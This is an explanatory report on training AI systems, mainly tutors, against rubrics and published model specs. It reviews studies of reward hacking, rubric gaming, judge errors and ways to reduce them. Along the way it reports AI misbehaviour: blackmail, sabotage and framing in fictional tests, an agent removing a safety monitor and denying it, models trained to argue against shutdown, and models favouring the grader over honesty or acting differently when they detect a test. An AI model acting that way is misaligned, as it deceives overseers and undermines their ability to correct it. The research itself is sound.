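A model can reason about a standard and still fail to meet it. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could follow safety rules and behaviour rules in the same response. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, followed more of both kinds of rule than Llama 3.1 8B, although it is also far larger. Even leading models didn't always follow the rules, especially when they had to follow both kinds at once.

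*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to apply whatever principles it receives. Each training prompt includes a constitution sampled from a large pool of human-supplied principles, so memorising any one set doesn't help. The model drafts an answer, critiques the draft and revises it. There is no correct answer to check against, so training measures improvement against the model's own drafts and a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers then test the model on principles and subjects that weren't in its training. A teacher could use such a model much like LearnLM, with the same drawback for students who work alone.

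### Taking the rubric away

A developer who wants the standard to apply without anyone stating it can use *self-distillation*. Two copies of one model take part. The teacher copy can see the rubric, and the student copy can't. In the on-policy version, the student copy writes the reply, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher copy's at every word:

P(next word | conversation, reply so far) → P(next word | rubric, conversation, reply so far).

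Suppose the reply begins "You got 2/5." Without the rubric, the model has a 20% chance of continuing with a question and a 60% chance of starting an explanation. With the rubric, the chances are 65% and 25%. Training raises the model's chance of asking a question without the rubric from 20% towards 65%. Each word gets its own target, whereas GRPO gives every word in a reply the same weight, and nobody has to combine verdicts into a total.

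The method can teach the model only what it can already do when it sees the rubric, because the teacher copy is the same model with extra text in its prompt. If the model can't diagnose a student's mistake, a criterion that requires a diagnosis won't help much.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included self-distillation among its comparisons. These are average scores over seven tests of writing, dialogue, medicine and science:

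| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| Self-distillation with the rubric | 36.6 | 37.6 |
| Imitation of responses selected by rubric | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum | 45.6 | 50.4 |

Self-distillation made both models worse. The larger model's scores fell most in creative writing, from 36.0 to 23.2, and in chat, from 19.1 to 9.7. Its HealthBench score also fell, from 31.4 to 27.0.

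The researchers gave self-distillation a smaller budget for generating text than the other methods, so the comparison is uneven. This would more easily explain a small gain than a loss, unless the models also learned to cut their replies short because of the smaller budget. Still, the evidence comes from one set of runs on two small models from the same family.

The underlying idea has worked in deliberative alignment, which also shows the model a text, collects its responses and removes the text before training. But deliberative alignment keeps only the responses that pass a filter and trains the model to imitate them whole. This may be safer than copying the teacher copy's predictions word by word, because a filter can remove responses where the model read the standard and still answered badly.

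### Rules or judgment

All of these methods need a written text. It can consist mostly of rules, such as "don't state the final answer before the student has tried", or mostly of values and reasons from which the model infers what to do. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish such documents but have little independent guidance on writing them.

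Anthropic has moved towards relying on Claude's judgment. Its earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026). The current one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes at length the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It is written mainly for Claude, and its listed contributors include several Claude models. All of Anthropic's other guidance and training is supposed to agree with it. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the document as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do.

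One practical reason for this approach, given in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is that Anthropic can't list and train on every situation in which Claude might misbehave. Claude can also use judgment in cases where a simple rule would lead to the wrong response. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, told Axios that saying something hard to hear can show care for a person, as long as it isn't harsh. A tutor that followed a rule to be encouraging in every reply might have trouble telling a student that her method doesn't work.

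OpenAI has made the fullest case for rules. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, has a small number of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), from March, gives several reasons for writing so much down:

- People outside the company can tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a decision, and can argue with the decision.
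- A model rarely knows a user's full situation, so specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable.
- A list of intended behaviours gives the company something to test. It has released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

It also answers the objection that a capable enough model could work everything out from an instruction to be helpful and safe. Greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs between values are right, and such a short instruction would leave all those decisions to the model. This seems correct for tutoring, given how much teachers disagree.

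Some rules become unnecessary. The Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also acknowledged in March that explicit rules would never cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. So both companies give much the same reason for relying on judgment. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version still consists of rules of action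 and, if anything, contrasts more with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also objects that some of what OpenAI removed, such as instructions to be curious and to love humanity, wasn't about style.

Two of the five values can conflict when a student pastes 1/2 + 1/3 into ChatGPT and asks for the answer. Faithfulness to her request favours giving her 5/6. Human agency favours asking her a question instead, because it includes strengthening people's ability to understand and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may suggest that a harder choice would serve her better, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would decide on reflection as her decision.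 So by default it should probably offer to work through the sum with her and give the answer if she still wants it. A school that wants a firmer tutor has to write that into the instructions.

Rules are easier to check than judgment, but GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that even assessments of how well a model follows its published spec can be difficult to interpret. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, a week after the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

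A domain standard can combine firm rules with explanations of their purpose. A firm rule suits the urgent first step in an emergency. But when a tutor should stop giving hints depends on too many things for a rule to cover, so the tutor would need to know what the hints are for.

### Do reasons carry over better than examples?

Relying on judgment makes sense only if it carries over to situations that training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. The tests placed the model in a situation where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of data:

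| Further training | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| The same with more data (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

In the first two training sets, the model always avoided the bad choice. To get more reasoning about ethics, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model to think carefully about its role and to act openly and within the rules. They removed the prompt before training, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. The reasoning was part of the visible answer, not a hidden chain of thought.

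The advice data is more interesting because it looked so different from the test. The user faced the dilemma, and Claude only gave advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model made bad choices 19% of the time, so conversations about ethics helped little unless the answers were good. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated test of behaviour than the models trained on situations like those in the original test.

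After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. A tutor trained on the leak test could likewise look safe on that test and still misbehave elsewhere, which is why the broader test matters.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that started from the constitution documents continued to do better throughout later reinforcement learning.

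These experiments mostly compare different examples for a model to imitate, so they don't show that reasons work better than rewards. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, and they don't consider their methods a replacement for it. The rewritten answers contained reasons, but they may also have been better in other ways. Anthropic ran all the tests on its own models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

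De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a much smaller test outside the company. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each example also included a first-person sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box, it boxed 94.5%.

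That sentence states the rule without giving a reason for it. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral one, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, which they can't explain. Other filler sentences helped less, and one raised the figure only to 21.5%. The content of the sentence therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't account for the whole effect.

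The researchers also trained models to show concern for animals and, separately, to argue against being shut down. Training on answers that explained the reasons for these behaviors strengthened both habits in new situations. So teaching reasons can spread a bad habit as well as a good one. A tutor that learned a persuasive but wrong explanation of why students need answers quickly might apply it to every subject.

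Behaviour a model learns this way may not last. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase the behaviour while leaving the model's general ability intact. The behaviour survived better when the original training also included ordinary answers that the model had written itself. A company that buys a well-trained tutor and trains it further on its own course material would need to test the teaching again.

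Good behaviour trained with rewards can also extend beyond the training tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that when models were rewarded for general traits instead of single tasks, their good behaviour extended to other subjects and to prompts designed to undermine it. Kutasov and colleagues got a smaller benefit by making their reinforcement learning more varied, for instance by describing tools that the model never needed. The breadth of the training may matter as much as whether it contains reasons.

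A similar experiment with tutors would be fairly cheap. A developer could train one tutor on conversations about fractions in which it holds back the answer, and another on the same conversations plus an explanation of why holding back helps that student. Both could then be tested with a student working on a chemistry problem and a traveller at a ticket counter who needs one phrase of Spanish. If the reasons carried over to new situations, the second tutor would be more likely to ask the chemistry student questions and give the traveller the phrase right away.

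## How a model learns to satisfy the rubric and not its purpose

When a model is trained against a rubric, a judge scores its replies, and the model can learn to raise its score without getting better at its job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Sometimes the judge credits a reply for a criterion it doesn't meet. At other times the judge is right about every criterion, but the reply is worse because the rubric left something out. A more accurate judge helps only with the first problem, so a developer needs to know which one she has.

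Suppose a criterion requires the tutor to say what mistake led the student to answer 2/5. The tutor writes, "Let's look closely at how you added these fractions." That remark fits any wrong sum. If the judge credits it as a diagnosis, training will make such remarks more common without making the tutor better at finding mistakes.

Now suppose the judge makes no mistakes. The tutor praises the student, recaps her work, explains that she can't add the tops and bottoms separately, asks whether 2/5 is bigger than 1/2 and tells her to draw both as strips. The tutor then adds four more paragraphs, one of which claims that fractions always need a common denominator, which is false for multiplication. The reply would still earn all 10 points on the six-criterion rubric used to compare replies A and B, because no criterion mentions length or other false statements.

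Both problems have occurred in real training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the derivation or explanation was missing. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes an AI tutor for groups of medical students. Rewards for friendliness could make the tutor overly agreeable, and when an early reward emphasised whether the students reached the right diagnosis, it learned to reveal the diagnosis prematurely. The students did reach the right diagnosis, so a more accurate judge wouldn't have helped. The teachers in Chang and colleagues' study may have noticed a milder case of the same problem when they preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor, although the two had nearly equal scores.

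### One judge for training and three for checking

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection. In each subject they trained the model twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models that had no influence on the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the responses on the same rubrics.

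Before training, the researchers compared each training judge with the majority verdict of the panel on the untrained model's responses:

| Judge and subject | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly gives credit | Wrongly refuses credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

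These are shares of all verdicts. Each member of the panel agreed with the other two 95% to 97% of the time. The researchers also compared the models with medical and science experts on a different set of answers and rubrics. There the panel members and GPT-OSS-120B all had an average F1 of about 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini had about 0.75. So on a fixed set of answers, GPT-4o-mini looked only a little worse than the best judges.

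To see what happened in training, the researchers checked the model every 25 steps and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = (weight of the newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the last check. Suppose a tutor gains credit for criteria worth 10 points in 25 steps, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 4 of those points. The exploitation rate is then 40%. This measure probably understates the problem, because it leaves out whatever the model could already do and counts a credit as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it.

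| Subject | GPT-4o-mini, first check | GPT-4o-mini, late in training | GPT-OSS-120B, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end, about two-thirds of the medical model's score gains from the weak judge were undeserved. With the strong judge, this share showed no upward trend but never came close to zero. For two larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the share followed much the same path with the weak judge in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

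The rate could rise somewhat even if the model learned no new way to exploit the judge, because real improvements get rarer as training goes on while the judge keeps making mistakes. But that doesn't fully explain the other results. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. It was still better than when it started, but more than half of the training had brought no further gain. With the strong judge, the model finished at 31.6.

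Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), another team largely at Scale AI, found a similar pattern with newer models in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, the score Claude gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

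The team argues that a judge with a fixed bias can't produce this result, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without reversing its direction. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the model changed, so the team also read the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science response ran to the length limit. The team suspects that generic criteria such as "well-organized" are the cause, because they appear in many rubrics and a trick that satisfies one earns points on every prompt whose rubric includes it. In a tutor's rubric, "encourages the student" would probably be such a criterion.

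### What the judges wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why each error happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The shares below are from the study, and the tutoring examples are invented:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
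|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Asks her to draw 2/5 and compare it with 1/2 | "Try drawing 2/5." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says that she added the tops and bottoms separately | "Can you really add fractions that way?" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Explains that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes | "The bottom number is called the denominator." |

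GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model seems to have accumulated more mistakes of the same kinds instead of discovering new ones. The categories are broad, though, so a model could learn several new tricks within one category without changing the mix.

Most of the errors also involve giving too much credit. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini withheld credit that Claude gave on at most 3.1% of criteria, far less often than it gave credit that Claude withheld. A judge looking for evidence that a response meets a criterion can usually find something close enough, especially in a long response.

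### A warning sign from the model itself

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no other judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. It uses the difference between what the model writes with the rubric in its prompt and what it writes without it. Self-distillation trains on the same difference, but here the researchers only measure it:

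1. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. They calculate how probable the model finds each word of those responses, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
3. They subtract one average from the other:

gap = (average log-probability per word without the rubric) − (average log-probability per word with it).

Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it. The gap in log probability is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22 per word. If training raises the second probability to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

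With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was at or near its highest at the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Across the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. One plausible explanation is that a model with the rubric in its prompt writes to meet the criteria directly, so learning tricks that only fool the judge would not bring its ordinary writing closer to what it writes with the rubric.

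The panel graded the responses written with the rubric, because the gap would be meaningless if those had also got worse. They stayed good throughout. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the rubric in its prompt, while training with the weak judge never got it above 0.38 without the rubric. The difference is less surprising given that a medical rubric often states the facts the answer should contain.

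### Planting a bias to see when gaming starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance what a judge overvalues, which makes it hard to say when a model began to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other only looks for a feature that has nothing to do with the task:

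reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the planted feature, 0 if it doesn't).

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and on HealthBench, with one planted feature at a time. They dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. That depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent answer:

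| Planted preference | Instructions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings and warm phrases | No gaming | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | No gaming |

The model seems to exploit a feature sooner when that feature is compatible with good work. In the first 60 steps, before any gaming, warm phrases were about as common in successful medical responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the model exploited them almost at once. Self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful responses, so learning to answer well initially discouraged it. This evidence comes from only six runs, but it suggests a problem for tutoring. Many good tutoring replies include praise and questions, so a model trained to tutor would probably be quick to exploit a judge that overrated them.

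Once the model had found a feature, the share of responses containing it usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for the format, the model produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without gaming, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

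The damage depended on which preference was planted. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a planted preference for warm phrases raised it only to 43.2, and a planted preference for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A general test might not catch this damage. When training on the instruction data taught the model to praise itself, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, the chat test, barely changed.

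Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs to find when gaming began. It had the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the honest judge's separate score. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at fixed intervals, missed three of the six cases. They tested the agent on finished runs with a single planted bias in each, whereas a real judge has many biases at once.

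### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

GPT-OSS-120B gave mostly deserved credit, but the model it trained still seems to have got worse at answering medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

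| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The self-internalization gap kept narrowing until the end of the run because the model was getting closer to what the rubric described, so the gap did not reveal the problem.

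A poor judge makes this problem worse too. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The effect was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The judges never saw HealthBench's rubrics, so the fact that those rubrics penalise more faults can't explain the smaller drop. The model's answers to these questions also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical prompts.

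### Rewarding what is there

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the kind of criteria that rubrics usually contain. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about the absence of something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules, made up 8.6%. Rezaei and colleagues had noticed the same imbalance in rubrics written in advance.

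The six-criterion tutoring rubric is a little better balanced. It gives 7 of its 10 points for things the reply contains and 3 for not leaking the answer, but leaking is the only fault it penalises.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that the medical model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria that called for a safety disclaimer, which a model can add to any answer. Criteria that required a specific factual statement, which the model has to know, carried about half of all the weight, but the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

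The researchers then followed each prompt through training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria had almost no relation to length. The share of claims that were wrong had almost no relation to how many presence criteria an answer met, so the model apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before. An extra false claim still harms a patient or a student, even if several true ones surround it.

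All of this evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. They didn't train a model on a better-balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away, and they ran each setting only once. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which uses rubrics to rank search results, provides some support. Removing the negative criteria cut agreement with human verdicts from 79.3% to 72.8%, a larger drop than from removing any other single part. But this result concerns how well a rubric measures quality, and a rubric that does this well can still be easy to exploit.

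Missing criteria can't be the whole explanation, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered part of the lost quality by changing only the aggregation rule. The decline can also begin early. In the paper's repeat of the medical training with a weighted sum, the score on physicians' held-out criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

### Do the judges just dislike long answers?

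After training, the medical model's answers were nearly three times as long, and conciseness fell more than any other quality. Perhaps the judges simply preferred short answers, and the trained model was better for anyone willing to read longer ones.

The instructions to the panel partly support this objection. Even without the rubrics, the judges had to rate a list of general qualities that included conciseness. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Even the correctness scale depends partly on length, because it is based on the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long with the same share of errors would get a lower mark.

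Without such instructions, language models don't usually penalise length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on padded and truncated answers to try to separate length from quality. Three judges preferred padding. Claude leaned slightly against it but nearly always chose a complete answer over a truncated one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length preference in 21 judges, but warns that this may not hold for other tasks. So a general dislike of long answers is unlikely, but the panel's instructions could have created one.

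*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a better test. Its two judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric, and their instructions also mentioned unnecessary verbosity. But under the same kind of instructions, they chose the trained model's writing in nearly every pair they decided. The instructions alone therefore don't make judges favour the untrained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and the other in 90%, so a verdict without a rubric can depend heavily on which model is judging.

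Shortening the medical answers in that study had barely improved their score on the physicians' criteria. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could still be part of the explanation. In a further test, judges blindly compared answers from two trained models capped at the same length. They preferred the model trained with ProRubric to the one trained on a weighted sum in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science, so the two models must differ in something besides length.

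The medical answers probably got worse, and their length was probably part of the problem. Neither study had physicians compare whole answers, and that comparison would settle the question better than another panel of models would.

### Models that reason about how they are graded

A habit such as self-praise can spread because it scored well, even if the model doesn't know it is being graded. But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that, during training aimed at their abilities, OpenAI's o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen. They did so in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment.

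The researchers say such reasoning isn't harmful in itself and successful reward hacking remained very rare during the same part of training. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, discusses those caveats and questions whether the published examples support the post's claims about them.

What a model writes about grading may have little effect on what it does, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

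A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the later version was far more likely to do what the grader rewarded, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

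Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

These studies didn't involve AI tutors, but the same thing could happen to one. A tutor might hold back the answer in conversations that look like tests but give it away when a student pastes in her homework. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal this, because they would all be grading the test conversations.

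## Making rubrics harder to game

Developers can reduce gaming by fixing a rubric before training or by changing how training uses it. The known remedies don't eliminate gaming, so developers still have to check the finished model for it.

### Attacking the rubric first

The padded tutoring reply that earned all 10 points, despite claiming that fractions always need a common denominator, was easy to invent. Models can invent such replies too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have them do so before training starts, in rounds:

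1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and names the flaw.
2. The usual judge grades the answer. If it misses any criterion, the attack has failed.
3. A second judge sees the task, the answer and the named flaw, but not the rubric. It decides whether the flaw is real and does serious harm.
4. If so, another model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

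The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital required only that the answer name Paris, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks. For the tutor, the attacker might submit the padded reply, and the repaired rubric might require every statement about maths to be true. The attacker might next rewrite the sum as 3/6 + 2/6 and leave the student to add 3 and 2. The rubric would then need a criterion for how much work a reply must leave her.

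The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers.

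They then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary chat requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On hard HealthBench questions, the trained models scored 2.0 to 3.3 points higher than the untrained ones. But the researchers didn't track undeserved credit during training, and they call their evidence about gaming indirect.

Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, though the developer runs this process only once per rubric. A bigger weakness is that the attacker and the second judge are the same model with different instructions. If that model fails to detect a false claim, the claim can remain uncorrected after every round. If it misclassifies a good teaching move as a flaw, the repaired rubric will penalise good teaching.

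### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also fail by giving the same score to an excellent answer and a merely good one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage. Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(score / β),

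where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the untrained tutor's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. After training, replies from the top tenth of scores make up about 63% of what the tutor writes, and replies from the bottom half make up less than 1%. If the rubric ranks the bottom half in the wrong order, students will hardly notice. If it puts the wrong replies at the top, students will see them most of the time.

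In the researchers' calculations, moderate training with a score that ranked only the top 10% of replies correctly came close to the best possible result. With a score that reversed the order of the top replies, quality looked acceptable early in training but then collapsed. The calculations assume that equally good replies always get equal scores, which isn't true of a rubric that rewards length.

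To help a rubric distinguish between the best answers, the researchers collect strong answers from other models and take the two that score highest. A model then looks for a difference between them and turns it into a new criterion. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Online rubric elicitation makes similar comparisons during training, using replies from the model being trained.

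The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on several versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared its answers with those of a stronger model of the same size:

| Rubric | Wins in medicine | HealthBench score | Wins in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
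| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and gave the final verdicts. The researchers chose this so that the two would reflect the same preferences, but the win rates therefore mainly show how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The gain on HealthBench is better evidence of quality because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria.

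Even the refined rubrics were poor at telling strong answers apart. When comparing two strong answers, the first drafts matched GPT-4.1's preference 40% of the time and the refined versions matched it 42% to 49% of the time, with ties counted as errors. With the refined rubrics, quality still fell when training went on long enough, but it fell later than with the first drafts.

Excellent answers also contain few mistakes, so comparing them gives a model less to write penalties about. Pairs of weaker answers produced somewhat more of the new penalties (57%, against 44% from excellent pairs). Rubrics already tend to have too few penalties, so it would make sense to combine this method with adversarial attacks.

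### Dropping criteria at random

Once training starts, a fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random share of the criteria each time:

reward = (weight of the kept criteria that the reply meets) / (weight of all the kept criteria).

At each step, the method scores all replies to a prompt on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra grading.

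Dropout changes how steady the reward is, but not which replies it favours on average. Suppose a reply could gain a 3-point lead either from one criterion worth 3 points or from three criteria worth 1 point each. If training drops half of the criteria, the first lead vanishes about half the time, while the second vanishes entirely only about one time in eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded less consistently than a reply that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

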